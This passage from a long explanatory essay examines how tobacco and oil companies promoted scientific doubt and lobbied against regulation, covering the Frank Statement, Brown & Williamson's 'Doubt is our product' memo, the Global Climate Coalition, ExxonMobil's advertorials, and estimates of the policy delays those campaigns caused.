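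I think this reply is right, but it applies mainly to people who infer the cause from the harm. Someone with direct evidence against the product, such as an experiment, has much less reason to change their mind when they learn of a second cause. There is also a mathematical exception. If asbestos multiplied the risk of lung cancer by the same factor in smokers and non-smokers, learning that a patient had worked with asbestos should not make smoking any less likely to be part of the explanation.

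Research on social media shows signs of a similar pattern. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers in leading journals and found that about half had an author with recent ties to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. Such ties were unusually common in research on why users share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how the platforms work. One would expect this if companies preferred to fund research on users, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the ties changed what anyone studied.

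### Whether real people are so easily misled

The policymakers in the first model reason well about the studies they see, but they do not consider why they were shown those studies. Suppose the policymaker in the worked example knew that 30 studies existed and that the propagandist would share every unfavourable one. Each of the 25 missing studies must then have had at least 5 successes. A study has an 83 percent chance of this if B's true success rate is 60 percent, but only a 37 percent chance if it is 40 percent. With this knowledge, the policymaker should see the same five studies and put the odds at about 14 million to one in favour of the true rate, 60 percent.

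Selective sharing fools people who don't know about the selection or don't allow for it, so the claim that it fools even rational people is too strong. In the experiments in *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2017), some participants corrected fully for evidence they had not been shown, but many ignored it completely. Legislators may do better than these participants because they have advisers, and lobbyists on the other side, to tell them what is missing.

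Lewandowsky, Pilditch and colleagues (2019), in *Influence and seepage*, built a similar model with real temperature records and found a limit to cherry-picking. Their simulated contrarians looked only at the latest few years of data, in which warming sometimes seems to stop. Even so, they came to accept global warming, unless they also read every trend as cooler than it was. The simulated public stayed unconvinced only when contrarians got far more attention than their numbers justified. This is consistent with Weatherall and colleagues' result, because these contrarians looked at short trends every year, including the rapid warming that a propagandist would have left out. It suggests that selection is hard to sustain when everyone can consult the same public record.

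Neither model can show what actually happened. Weatherall and colleagues argue that theirs, combined with the historical record, gives strong reasons to think the tobacco industry's strategy was an important cause of delay. The model makes this more plausible, but it leaves out other explanations they mention, such as the industry's political donations and the fact that many doctors and legislators smoked.

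### What would help

Ignoring research that a company has paid for would protect people against biased production, if the funding is disclosed, but not against selective sharing, where the studies are independent. It would also mean ignoring good research.

In the worked example, a policymaker who knows that the five unfavourable studies came from a set of 30 is very hard to mislead, so it may help to ask how many studies there were in total. Weatherall and colleagues recommend consulting as many scientists as possible and watching for arguments that keep returning to the same few studies. They also want funders to pay for a few large studies instead of many small ones, or scientists to pool small studies before publishing. Either change would leave a propagandist with less to share, though a few large studies could all have the same flaw.

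Industrial selection is harder to counter. Holman and Bruner found that public grants made the problem worse when they went to the most productive scientists, because company money had made some of those scientists productive. Grants helped when the public funder ignored industry-funded work in judging productivity. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto doubt that a funder could reliably identify such work, since scientists often fail to disclose their funding. In their model, awarding some grants at random weakened the company's influence. Most real proposals for grant lotteries would include only applications that had passed a quality check.

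To address distraction research, O'Connor and Freeborn suggest that a public body collect industry money and decide which scientists receive it. They also propose requiring any company that publicises research on other causes to present the evidence on its own product as well. Coca-Cola, for example, could promote studies of exercise only if it also told people about the evidence linking soda to diabetes. Such a rule would be hard to write in a country with strong free speech protections, and companies would probably dispute which evidence is relevant.

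## How companies told the public the science was unsettled

On 4 January 1954, the tobacco industry ran a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, which most smokers read even though they never read scientific studies.

### The Frank Statement

The Tobacco Industry Research Committee (TIRC) announced its formation in an advertisement, *A Frank Statement To Cigarette Smokers* (1954), which reached an estimated 43 million Americans, according to papers from a 1995 lawsuit in Florida. The advertisement's 14 sponsors included tobacco growers and warehouse owners as well as cigarette makers.

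The sponsors acknowledged that the scientists behind the recent mouse experiments were "doctors of professional standing", and called it "a matter of deep concern" that anyone even suspected cigarettes of causing a serious disease. But they said that lung cancer had many possible causes, that the authorities did not agree on which was to blame, and that there was "no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes". They also said they believed that their products were "not injurious to health".

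The claim that the authorities disagreed was roughly true in 1954, since Judge Kessler later found that there was no scientific consensus until 1964. The weakest claim was that the statistics could apply "with equal force" to many other aspects of modern life. Wynder, Graham, Doll and Hill had compared lung cancer patients with other patients, who also lived modern lives but smoked less.

The sponsors also said that people's health was "paramount to every other consideration in our business", and pledged money for research into "all phases of tobacco use and health". These promises probably mattered more than the denials. Smokers expect a manufacturer to defend its product, but an offer to find out the truth gave worried smokers a reason to wait for an answer. Few of the committee's grants went towards finding that answer.

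### "Doubt is our product"

SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* describes a nine-page Brown & Williamson paper from 1969 that contains the tobacco industry's best-known sentence, which begins "Doubt is our product." In the paper, Brown & Williamson described doubt as the best way to compete with the "body of fact" about smoking and disease that the public already had in mind. Doubt would also establish a controversy, which would give the company a chance to "put across the real facts". The company proposed printing defensive text inside cigarette advertisements. It designed such advertisements for its KOOL brand and tested them on focus groups.

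Nobody knows for certain who wrote the paper, and Trinity College lists the author as unknown. SourceWatch makes an "educated guess" that Robert Pittman, a brand marketing supervisor, wrote it with help from three marketing executives. It bases the guess on a vice president's memo ordering the project, which is filed beside the paper.

The paper is excellent evidence of the method of casting doubt, but poor evidence of what Brown & Williamson knew. The marketing staff who wrote it may never have seen the company's research, and they may have believed that the link with lung cancer was a "false conviction", as a list of objectives filed with the proposal calls it. The 1963 memo on nicotine by the company's lawyer is much better evidence of what the company knew.

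A less famous memo from 1972 is stronger evidence of the industry's strategy because it describes what the industry had already done. In it, Fred Panzer, a vice president of the Tobacco Institute, called the strategy "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it", according to Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Institute*.

### The Global Climate Coalition

Oil companies often made their case on climate through groups. The most important was the Global Climate Coalition, which the National Association of Manufacturers started in June 1989. *Advocating inaction* (Brulle, 2022) counted 16 member organisations at the start and 79 two years later. Oil and gas organisations averaged only 15 percent of the membership, while electric utilities and the coal, steel and rail industries together made up 45 percent. But the American Petroleum Institute (API) represented all the major oil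 companies, and William O'Keefe of the API came to run the coalition.

By 1990 the coalition had settled on three arguments: the science was uncertain, cutting emissions would damage the economy, and developing countries would have to act too.

In December 1995 Lenny Bernstein, a Mobil scientist who co-chaired the coalition's science committee, drafted a primer on climate change. Climate Files' *1995 Global Climate Coalition Draft Climate Change Science Primer* quotes his view that the basis for the greenhouse effect and the potential impact of human emissions "is well established and cannot be denied". He also reviewed the theories of Patrick Michaels, Richard Lindzen and other scientists who rejected the mainstream view, and found the theories "not convincing".

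That same month, the coalition cited both men in its bulletin. It also wrote there that "no credible scientific evidence exists" that human activity had changed the climate, according to the Climate Investigations Center's *The Global Climate Coalition* (2019). The committee cut Bernstein's pages on the contrarians before releasing the primer.

Bernstein called the *potential* effect of emissions undeniable, which is more cautious than Brulle's statement that the coalition's own scientists had shown human-driven climate change to be an established fact. A person could accept Bernstein's claim and still doubt that the effect had already appeared, so the coalition had some defence for its claim about evidence. That defence was weak once the IPCC had announced, also that December, that it could detect a human influence. It is much harder to defend the coalition's promotion of two scientists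 whose arguments its own reviewer had just rejected.

In 1996 the coalition sent journalists a memo accusing the IPCC of "scientific cleansing" because of edits to a chapter led by the climate scientist Ben Santer. Frederick Seitz, the former adviser to R.J. Reynolds, joined the attack in *The Wall Street Journal*. Bert Bolin, the IPCC's chairman, called the allegations "completely unjustified", and another IPCC official thought the effort "totally ineffective". BP left the coalition in October 1996 and Ford in 1999.

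### A plan with a measure of success

In April 1998, four months after governments agreed the Kyoto climate treaty, someone leaked a draft climate science communications plan to *The New York Times*. Representatives of Exxon, Chevron, the utility Southern Company and several conservative and libertarian organisations had developed it, according to Climate Files' *1998 American Petroleum Institute Global Climate Science Communications Team Action Plan*.

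The goal of the American Petroleum Institute's *Global Climate Science Communications Action Plan* was for most Americans to recognise that "significant uncertainties exist in climate science". The plan called for surveys of public opinion before and during the campaign to measure progress. It defined "victory" as the point when average citizens recognised the uncertainties and when people who promoted Kyoto on the basis of existing science seemed "out of touch with reality", a line quoted in the Center for International Environmental Law's *Smoke and Fumes* (2017). The plan also included a science data centre, set up as an educational charity with respected climate scientists as advisers and staff on loan from companies. Cigarette makers had promised something similar in 1954.

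Climate science did contain significant uncertainties, as climate scientists agreed. But the drafters proposed to measure only whether people had heard about those uncertainties, not whether they also knew what scientists had established. A campaign could therefore fully meet its goal while leaving the public worse informed.

The plan shows what its drafters intended, but not whether they carried it out. Brulle found no sign that the Global Climate Coalition, or the group it had worked with against the Kyoto Protocol, ran a significant public relations campaign in 1998. This was partly because members thought the Senate would block the treaty anyway.

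### What ExxonMobil's chief executives said

ExxonMobil's leaders made the case for doubt in their own names. Supran and Oreskes (2020), in *Addendum to 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'*, collected statements by Lee Raymond and his successor, Rex Tillerson:

| Year | Speaker | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Raymond | Scientists do not appear to agree about the effect of fossil fuels |
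| 2002 | Raymond | Nobody has demonstrated the link between fossil fuels and warming |
| 2005 | Raymond | Natural variability involves sun spots and the wobble of the Earth |
| 2010 | Tillerson | Greenhouse gases contribute, but no available model is "competent" |
| 2012 | Tillerson | Carbon dioxide "will have a warming impact" of a size that is very hard to predict |
| 2013 | Tillerson | It remains uncertain what the "principal drivers" of climate change are |

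Raymond's statement in 2002 is the hardest to excuse. A year earlier, ExxonMobil's principal climate scientist, Haroon Kheshgi, had helped write the IPCC summary that attributed most of the previous 50 years' warming to human activities. Raymond was free to disagree with him, but he spoke for the company ("we in ExxonMobil"), and his listeners would not have guessed that its leading expert had endorsed the opposite conclusion.

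By 2012 Tillerson had conceded more, accepting that carbon dioxide warms the planet and disputing only how much. Exxon had long since made its own forecasts of that warming.

### The study of 187 documents

A critic can always find a few bad quotations, so the broader comparison by Supran and Oreskes in 2017 carries more weight. They read the abstract, introduction and conclusion of each document, skimmed or read the rest, and allowed for mixed positions as well as acceptance and doubt. The percentages for acceptance leave out documents that took no position:

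| Type of document | Total | Took a position | Accepted human-caused warming | Doubted that the problem was solvable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | 32 | 20 | 16 (80%) | 3 of 32 (9%) |
| Peer-reviewed | 72 | 47 | 39 (83%) | 2 of 72 (3%) |
| Other publications | 47 | 35 | 23 (66%) | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Advertorials | 36 | 26 | 3 (12%) | 23 of 36 (64%) |

Of the 26 advertorials that took a position, 21 (81 percent) expressed doubt and two were mixed. In 1997 Mobil said in *The New York Times* that the science was "too uncertain to mandate a plan of action". In 2000 ExxonMobil ran an advertorial called "Unsettled Science" with a graph of past sea temperatures in the Sargasso Sea, part of the North Atlantic. Lloyd Keigwin, who had produced the data, called this use of them "very misleading" because temperatures in one part of the ocean do not represent global temperatures.

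The 80 percent figure for internal documents depends on how Supran and Oreskes treated doubt expressed before 1990, when nearly all of those documents were written. They considered such doubt reasonable, so they counted many mixed documents as accepting human-caused warming. Without that rule, 61 percent of the internal documents were mixed, 17 percent accepted human-caused warming outright and 22 percent doubted it. Exxon's staff mostly thought that warming was likely and that much about it was uncertain, but the advertorials told the public only about the uncertainty.

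Supran and Oreskes estimate that each advertorial cost about $31,000 in 2016 dollars and could reach millions of readers, while a typical peer-reviewed paper had tens to hundreds.

### ExxonMobil's objections

ExxonMobil first responded by pointing to a few sentences in two advertorials. Oreskes and Supran (2017) answered in *Yes, ExxonMobil misled the public* that both advertorials were already in their sample.

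Vijay Swarup, the company's vice president of research and development, made a more serious reply in 2020 in the journal that had published the study. According to InsideClimate News' *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research*, he repeated the objection that Supran and Oreskes had compared Mobil's advertisements with Exxon's science, and added that they had examined only a tiny share of Mobil's advertorials, from a collection that the campaign group Greenpeace had chosen. He cited a critical review by Kimberly Neuendorf, a professor at Cleveland State University.

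Supran and Oreskes (2020), in *Reply to Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'*, pointed out that ExxonMobil had paid Neuendorf for the review to defend itself in court, which Swarup did not disclose. That is a good reason to read the review sceptically, but it does not show that the review is wrong. To answer the complaint about the sample, Supran and Oreskes searched the newspaper's archive, examined 1,448 advertisements and found more that took a position on warming. For 1989 to 2004, 28 of 39 (72 percent) expressed doubt and eight (21 percent) accepted human-caused warming. They say that this strengthened their conclusion. The conclusion still held, but both percentages moved somewhat in ExxonMobil's favour.

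Swarup's point about the two companies is his best one, but it doesn't cover the advertorials published after the merger. In the larger sample, 12 of the 16 advertorials from 2000 to 2004 that took a position still expressed doubt. The earlier advertorials have to be judged by what Mobil itself knew. In a 1983 status report, Mobil noted that doubling carbon dioxide could warm the world by 1.7 to 3.3°C and that governments might restrict fossil fuels, though it also stressed the uncertainty. From 1991 it gave Columbia University $25,000 a year for climate modelling. These documents mostly show that Mobil had access to good science. Bernstein's primer is stronger evidence, because he worked for Mobil. Less than two years after he called the potential effect of human emissions undeniable, Mobil told newspaper readers that "we still don't know what role man-made greenhouse gases might play".

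### Two sides in every story

Reporters who cannot judge a dispute usually quote someone from each side. This habit is sensible in a story about taxes, but in a story about science it can produce false balance, because readers who see one scientist for and one against cannot tell that the first speaks for nearly the whole field. Companies therefore only had to make sure that a contrarian was available for comment, not persuade reporters that the contrarian was right.

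In 1992, the day before the IPCC presented new findings, the Global Climate Coalition held a press conference at which Michaels and the physicist Fred Singer argued that there was "essentially no scientific evidence for global warming". Its public relations firm, E. Bruce Harrison, briefed reporters, placed opinion articles and looked for outside experts to support the coalition's position. The 1998 plan also included playing up "both sides" with journalists, according to AP's *climate disinformation leaves lasting mark as world heats*. The Climate Investigations Center found that the coalition relied on the same small group of scientists into the early 2000s, so the opposing side was much smaller than it appeared in print.

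It is harder to say how much this changed what people believed. In Weatherall and colleagues' model, balanced reporting slowed policymakers' learning but did not stop it. Supran and Oreskes cite an experiment by Cooper and Nownes in which a real ExxonMobil advertorial substantially affected how important readers considered an issue. The experiment is evidence that paid opinion can influence readers, but it tested an advertisement rather than a balanced news story, and readers can change how important they consider an issue without changing their minds about the science.

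Mobil may also have used its advertorials to try to shift newspapers' editorial positions. Drilled and DeSmog's *Readers for Sale* reports that such programmes had this aim, but calls it debatable whether they succeeded. Almost every major news outlet now sells companies similar space.

### From the science to the remedy

Industry groups argued about cost as early as they disputed the science. In July 1989 the Global Climate Coalition released a study claiming that a 20 percent cut in emissions would raise power costs by 20 percent for industry and 15 percent for households. The emphasis had changed by September 1997, when, with the IPCC's finding on record, the coalition and its allies launched a $13 million campaign against the planned Kyoto treaty. The campaign's theme was "It's not global and it won't work", and it warned of higher petrol prices and a weaker economy.

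ExxonMobil's advertorials also changed from 2005, when 15 of them accepted human-caused warming, but none stated outright that climate change is real and human-caused. Fourteen accepted it only by implication, for instance by describing research into low-emission technology without explaining why it was needed. Thirteen of the 15 used the word "risk", which lets a company sound concerned about something without saying that it is happening.

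*Rhetoric and frame analysis of ExxonMobil's climate change communications* (Supran and Oreskes, 2021) used computer analysis to compare the wording of 180 documents. It found that the company's public language relied heavily on "risk" and on consumer "demand" for energy. Talk of demand shifts responsibility from the company that sells the fuel to the people who burn it, much as cigarette makers told juries that smokers had made their own choice. The argument is partly true, since people do want to drive and heat their homes, but Mobil had also campaigned against policies that would have reduced the demand. Its 1997 advertorial warned readers of a future with "carpooling in; sport utility vehicles out".

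The company treated technology in a similarly uneven way. It promoted its own research into future low-emission fuels, but in a 2001 advertorial it urged "realism" about renewable energy. The advertorial noted that wind power received tax subsidies but did not mention the much larger subsidies for fossil fuels.

These arguments about cost and technology count as lobbying, however one-sided. But the older claim that the science was unsettled never quite disappeared. In 2017 Tillerson told Congress he did not believe the scientific consensus supported calling greenhouse gases the "key" factor in rising temperatures. In 2020 the National Black Chamber of Commerce, which ExxonMobil had funded, still said there was "no sound science" behind global warming.

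Oil companies now have reason to stress in court that the science was widely known, as Shell does in the typhoon case. Yet Shell was a founding member of the Global Climate Coalition, which told Congress in 1989 that the evidence of harm was inconclusive.

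## How much delay doubt and lobbying caused

Cigarette makers and oil companies clearly tried to delay laws, but it is much harder to show that they succeeded. For a single bill, an estimate needs two numbers:

Expected cost of a campaign = reduction in the bill's chance of passing × benefit of the law

If a law would save 10,000 lives and a campaign cuts its chance of passing from 60 to 50 percent, the expected loss is 1,000 lives. Researchers can often estimate the lives saved reasonably well, but the 60 percent is harder to estimate because it is the chance the law would have had without the campaign, which nobody can observe.

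### Tobacco laws and the price of a lost year

American laws followed the Surgeon General's 1964 report at very different speeds:

| Measure | Took effect | Years after 1964 |
|---|---|---|
| Warning on cigarette packs | 1966 | 2 |
| Ban on radio and television advertising | 1971 | 7 |
| Warning in other advertisements | 1972 | 8 |
| Limits on smoking in public places, Minnesota | 1975 | 11 |
| Ban on smoking in nearly all indoor workplaces, California | 1995 | 31 |
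| Regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | 2009 | 45 |

The 1964 starting date is unfair to the companies in some rows. The 1964 committee dealt with smokers, and the Surgeon General did not conclude that secondhand smoke causes lung cancer until 1986, nine years before California's law. The FDA first tried to regulate cigarettes in 1996, but the companies sued, and in 2000 the Supreme Court ruled five to four that Congress had not given the agency that power. The lawsuit helps to explain the last 13 of the 45 years, but doubt about the science had little to do with it because the case was about the meaning of a statute.

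*Averted lung cancer deaths due to reductions in cigarette smoking* (Islami, Nargis and colleagues, 2025) reports that smoking among American men fell from 51.2 percent in 1965 to 13.2 percent in 2022, and among women from 33.7 to 10.0 percent. Men's smoking peaked in the 1950s and stayed roughly level until the early 1960s. The sustained decline began after the 1964 report.

Islami and colleagues estimated how many lives this saved by projecting how many people in each age group would have died of lung cancer without the decline, then subtracting the number who did. The difference from 1970 to 2022 was about 3.86 million deaths. Much of that total depends on assuming that women's death rates would otherwise have kept rising towards men's. When they instead held every group's rate at its observed peak, the total fell to 2.17 million, and the figure for women fell from 1.61 million to 0.47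 million.

Estimates that include other diseases are higher. The University of Michigan's *Millions of lives saved since surgeon general's tobacco warning 50 years ago* reports that tobacco control prevented 8 million early deaths between 1964 and 2012. The share of expected deaths it prevented rose from 11 percent in the first decade to 48 percent from 2004 to 2012, because many people who quit or never started smoking would not have fallen ill until decades later. In *Estimating Benefits of Past, Current, and Future Reductions in Smoking Rates*, van Meijgaard and Fielding (2012) credit tobacco control with up to 14 percent of the gain in American life expectancy since 1960.

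Because the benefits grow over time, a one-year delay loses more than the average yearly benefit. Suppose a law saves 10,000 lives in its first year, 20,000 in its second and 30,000 in its third, for a total of 60,000. If it starts a year late, it will have saved only 30,000 by the same date. The delay therefore loses 30,000 lives, the number the law would have saved in its third year, rather than the yearly average of 20,000.

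*The US SimSmoke tobacco control policy model* estimates that policies adopted after 1993 prevented about 436,000 deaths by 2017. The average was fewer than 20,000 a year, but the figure for 2017 alone was about 56,000. Starting all the policies a year later would have removed that last year's benefit, so about 56,000 more people would have died by 2017. A year's delay to everything done since 1964 would have led to many more deaths. If tobacco control now prevents 48 percent of smoking deaths and nearly 400,000 people a year still die from smoking, it prevents more than 350,000 deaths a year. That figure is rough because it combines two models.

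None of these calculations shows how many years of delay the industry caused. They also attribute nearly the whole decline in smoking to tobacco control, even when people quit because of something they read in a newspaper.

### The 1965 labelling law

Warnings in cigarette advertisements are the best case for measuring a delay, because a government agency had already ordered them. In June 1964 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices misleading advertising, issued a rule requiring packs and advertisements to warn that smoking may cause death from cancer and other diseases. Senator Maurine Neuberger of Oregon was planning a bill to confirm the agency's power over cigarette advertising and labels, according to the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society. Several states were considering their own warnings.

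The cigarette makers asked Congress to settle the matter instead, and brought doctors to its hearings to dispute that smoking causes disease. They had opposed any label, but a single mild one had advantages over a strong federal warning and a different one in each state. The law Congress passed in 1965 required packs to state that smoking "may be hazardous". It barred states from requiring any other health warning on packs, and barred both the states and the FTC from requiring warnings in advertisements until July 1969. Lawyers call it preemption when a higher level of government stops lower ones from making their own rules.

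The FTC wanted cigarette advertisements to carry the warning in 1965, but they did not do so until 1972, after the agency reached an agreement with the major companies. Some of that roughly seven-year delay might have happened anyway, since the industry disputed the FTC's authority and could have challenged the rule in court. The harm from the delay is much less well established than the delay itself, because it is unclear how many people a line of text in an advertisement would have persuaded to quit.

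The industry expected more doubt to help when the 1965 restrictions ran out. An industry text from the late 1960s, reproduced by the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society, counted more than 13 bills in Congress and described the outlook for 1969 as "far less optimistic". It reported discussion of a large advertising campaign to "re-establish the smoking and health controversy". This is good evidence that people in the industry thought of doubt as a way to stop laws, but in this instance it had limited success. Congress strengthened the label and banned broadcast advertising. (The ban had a benefit for the companies too, since it ended the free airtime that broadcasters had been obliged to give to anti-smoking messages.)

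The same law widened federal preemption by barring states from imposing any "requirement or prohibition based on smoking and health" on cigarette advertising. In 1992 the Supreme Court ruled in *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* that this wording blocked smokers from claiming that advertisements after 1969 should have carried clearer warnings, though they could still sue for fraud. The warning label also supported the companies' argument to juries that smokers knew the risks.

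### Addiction and tobacco-state politics

The tobacco industry can argue that smoking would have declined slowly whatever it said, because nicotine is addictive. The best evidence for this is that most American physicians still smoked in 1964, when Surgeon General Luther Terry urged them to advise their patients to quit. Physicians were better able than almost anyone to judge the research, so it seems unlikely that newspaper advertisements had kept most of them smoking.

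Tobacco-state politics also explains much of the delay. Southern Democrats chaired many powerful congressional committees in the 1960s, and their voters included tobacco growers. Growers were furious when Surgeon General William Stewart told a North Carolina audience that the state's tobacco economy mattered little compared with the lives lost to smoking. A senator could believe Stewart about cancer and still vote to protect those growers.

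But addiction explains why smokers kept smoking better than it explains why Congress waited. It also made delay more harmful, since each year brought new teenage smokers who would later struggle to quit. In 1994 the companies were still denying that nicotine was addictive. The argument about tobacco states is stronger. It reduces the share of the delay attributable to doubt, but it reduces the share attributable to lobbying less, because the companies and the growers often wanted the same thing from Congress.

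### The Waxman-Markey bill

The best estimate for climate concerns a single bill, the American Clean Energy and Security Act, usually called Waxman-Markey. It would have capped total emissions and let companies trade permits to emit, cutting US emissions to 17 percent below their 2005 level by 2020 and 83 percent below it by 2050. Drexel University's *Fossil Fuel Industries* notes that the bill passed the House of Representatives in June 2009 by 219 votes to 212. It died in the Senate the following summer.

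In 2019, the economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode published an estimate of how much lobbying had hurt a US climate bill's chances of passing. Meng explains in *Political lobbying and climate policy* that the main difficulty was that lobbying records show what a company spent but not whether it stood to gain or lose. They solved this with a prediction market in which people had bet on whether the United States would adopt such a law, using the price of a bet as a daily estimate of the chance.

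They then looked at how the share prices of companies that lobbied moved as the bill's chance of passing changed. If that chance rises by 10 percentage points and a company's shares fall by 1 percent as a result, investors expect the company to be worth about 10 percent less if the bill passes than if it fails. This method does not rely on what companies said about the bill. Gabbatiss (2019), in *Lobbying against key US climate regulation 'cost society $60bn', study finds*, lists Boeing, Marathon Oil, Walmart and Ford among the expected losers, and General Electric and the Pacific Gas and Electric Company among the expected winners.

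Companies with more at stake spent more on lobbying, and the two sides spent similar amounts, but the losers got more for their money. Meng and Rode put these results into a mathematical model of companies competing to influence a law. They calculated that lobbying as a whole cut the bill's chance of passing by 13 percentage points, from 55 to 42 percent according to Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy*. Earlier research had valued the climate damage the law would have prevented at $467 billion, so the expected cost of the lobbying was:

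0.13 × $467 billion = about $60 billion

This is a large effect, but even without any lobbying the bill would have had only slightly better than even odds of passing. Meng lists other reasons for its defeat: the death of Senator Ted Kennedy, which cost the Democrats their filibuster-proof majority; President Obama's decision to put health care first; and the rise of the Tea Party. The $60 billion estimate may also be too high, because Obama later tried to cut emissions through the Environmental Protection Agency, and those rules could have achieved some of the same reductions.

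The method cannot classify private companies such as Koch Industries as winners or losers, because they have no share price. The 13-point estimate also depends on the model of how lobbying works, which is harder to test than the share prices. Meng and Rode could not determine why the losers were more effective, though they suggest that these companies may have organised better or known more about how the bill would affect them.

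Most importantly, the estimate measures the effect of lobbying rather than the effect of doubt. Walmart, for example, could tell a senator that the bill would raise its costs without disputing climate science.

### Counting the money

Total spending is easier to measure than influence. In *The climate lobby*, Brulle (2018) searched federal lobbying reports for terms such as "global warming" and "cap and trade", then counted each sector's spending as climate lobbying in proportion to its matching reports. The total for 2000 to 2016 was more than $2 billion, or 3.9 percent of all federal lobbying spending. Companies that produced or used fossil fuels, along with general business associations, outspent environmental groups and renewable energy companies by about ten to one. Electric utilities spent the most, at $554 million, compared with $370 million for the fossil fuel sector.

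| Congress | Climate hearings | Climate bills | Lobbying, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–02 | 18 | 64 | 58 |
| 2003–04 | 7 | 80 | 58 |
| 2005–06 | 20 | 100 | 93 |
| 2007–08 | 157 | 124 | 443 |
| 2009–10 | 107 | 248 | 716 |
| 2011–12 | 41 | 114 | 315 |
| 2013–14 | 53 | 234 | 229 |
| 2015–16 | 51 | 92 | 154 |

Lobbying spending on climate bills rose when a serious law looked possible and fell after Republicans won the House in 2010. It peaked in 2009, the year Waxman-Markey passed the House. Because companies spent most on the bills that came closest to passing, high spending is poor evidence that lobbying defeated them.

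The ten-to-one ratio also does not mean that ten dollars were spent opposing climate laws for every dollar spent supporting them. Some utilities that burned natural gas expected to profit from Waxman-Markey and lobbied for it. Others belonged to both a coalition that supported climate legislation and one that opposed it, perhaps to get better terms if a law passed.

Brulle does not estimate what the money achieved, but he cites a study of 98 policy issues by Baumgartner and colleagues, which found that resources had few consistent effects and that existing policy had a huge advantage. This fits fairly well with Meng and Rode's result, despite the apparent conflict. If lobbying works best for people defending existing policy, companies that stood to lose from Waxman-Markey would have had an advantage even when their opponents spent as much.

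Figures for the groups that spread doubt require even more care. Brulle, in *Institutionalizing delay*, found that 91 organisations opposed to climate action had a combined income of just over $900 million a year. Most of these organisations also worked on taxes, health care and other issues, so the total is not a budget for climate denial. To correct for this, Brulle, Hall and colleagues (2021), in *Obstructing action*, sorted more than 615,000 documents from 128 such groups by topic. They assumed that each group's share of spending on climate or energy matched its share of documents on those topics. They estimated this spending at about $36 million a year from 2003 to 2018, out of $616 million in average yearly contributions.

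Documents are a crude measure of spending, since a television campaign costs more than a blog post. But even if the true figure were twice as high, it would still be well below the average spent on climate lobbying. The share that came from oil companies is unknown, because Brulle and colleagues could not identify the donors behind 74 percent of the groups' contributions. Even a small budget may still have had a large effect, since passing on a few convenient studies costs very little.

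### Whether doubt reached lawmakers

In *Network structure and influence of the climate change counter-movement*, Farrell (2015) tried to trace the spread of doubt by mapping 4,556 people with ties to 164 contrarian organisations and identifying which organisations had received money from ExxonMobil or the Koch family foundations. The funded organisations were more central, meaning they more often linked other organisations together.

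Farrell also compared the wording of 40,785 of the groups' texts with what newspapers, presidents and members of Congress said about climate from 1993 to 2013. The groups' language grew more similar over time to that of the news media and presidents, and groups with corporate funding resembled the news most. Similarity to speeches in Congress did not discernibly grow, although Congress is where a campaign to block laws would most need to succeed.

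Similar wording is also weak evidence of influence. A reporter who debunks a think tank's claim will use many of the same words as one who repeats it, and a news story may resemble a think tank's text because both discuss the same treaty. The amount a group received in corporate donations made no difference to how central it was, which would be surprising if the money had made it central. Companies may have chosen groups that were already well connected.

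A related study of polarisation has the same problem. *Study looks at the role of corporate funding in climate change discussion* (Shelton, 2015) reports Farrell's finding that corporate-funded groups wrote increasingly about natural climate cycles and the benefits of carbon dioxide, unlike unfunded groups. Farrell takes this as evidence that funding influenced what the groups wrote, but it could also mean that companies preferred to fund groups already inclined to say such things. The study measured polarisation in what organisations wrote, not in how people voted.

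*Foundations of climate change denial* reports that more than 99 percent of climate scientists agree that people are the main cause of warming, but only 53 percent of Americans believe that most scientists think warming is happening. A campaign of doubt would produce roughly this kind of confusion, though party loyalty could produce some of it too. Confusion also may not explain all opposition to climate policy, since voters who know the science may still oppose a tax on petrol.

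Doubt and lobbying are also hard to separate because one can replace the other. *Climate policy conflict in the U.S. states* describes how the Reagan administration's open attack on environmental rules provoked a backlash, after which opponents of the rules learned to attack the science behind them instead. If so, doubt let them avoid an argument that was unpopular with voters. Lobbyists can also raise doubts in private meetings, where no scientist is present to answer them.

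### Whether politics would have failed anyway

The journalist Nathaniel Rich made the best-known case that politics failed before organised denial began. *Losing Earth* (2018) describes the years from 1979 to 1989 as a time when scientists agreed on the basics, some leading Republicans wanted action and industry had not yet mobilised against it. In November 1989, ministers from more than 60 countries met at Noordwijk, in the Netherlands, to discuss freezing emissions. The United States, supported by Britain, Japan and the Soviet Union, prevented a binding commitment. John Sununu, the White House chief of staff, later told Rich that other leaders had also wanted to look supportive without promising anything costly. Rich concluded that people struggle to make sacrifices now for later generations.

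The writer Naomi Klein replied that Rich had mistaken the free-market politics of the 1980s for human nature. The timing also fits his account less neatly than he suggests. The Global Climate Coalition had formed five months before Noordwijk, and the Marshall Institute's report attributing warming to the sun had been well received in the White House. Still, the coalition was too new to have achieved much, and the institute's physicists had political motives of their own. Rich is probably right that oil companies did not cause the failure at Noordwijk. But that was only one missed opportunity, and more than half of all carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have occurred since then.

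Free-riding is a better general explanation, because it applies to every year. Suppose cutting a ton of emissions costs a country $40 and prevents $100 of damage worldwide, only $10 of it within its own borders. The world gains $60, but the country loses $30, so each government prefers to let others act. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that set no limits for developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. The 95 included senators who accepted the science, such as John Kerry.

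The coalition's $13 million advertising campaign began two months after that vote, so the campaign cannot have influenced it. The coalition had been making the same argument about developing countries since 1990 and may have helped spread it. But this was ordinary lobbying, and many senators would probably have worried about foreign competition without it.

Replacing fossil fuels was also expensive. Wind and especially solar power cost far more in 1997 than they do now, so a government that acted early would have paid more. But prices fell partly because some governments subsidised clean energy when it was still expensive, and earlier American policy might have brought them down sooner. The oil industry's economic studies left out this possible benefit.

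### Countries with weaker campaigns

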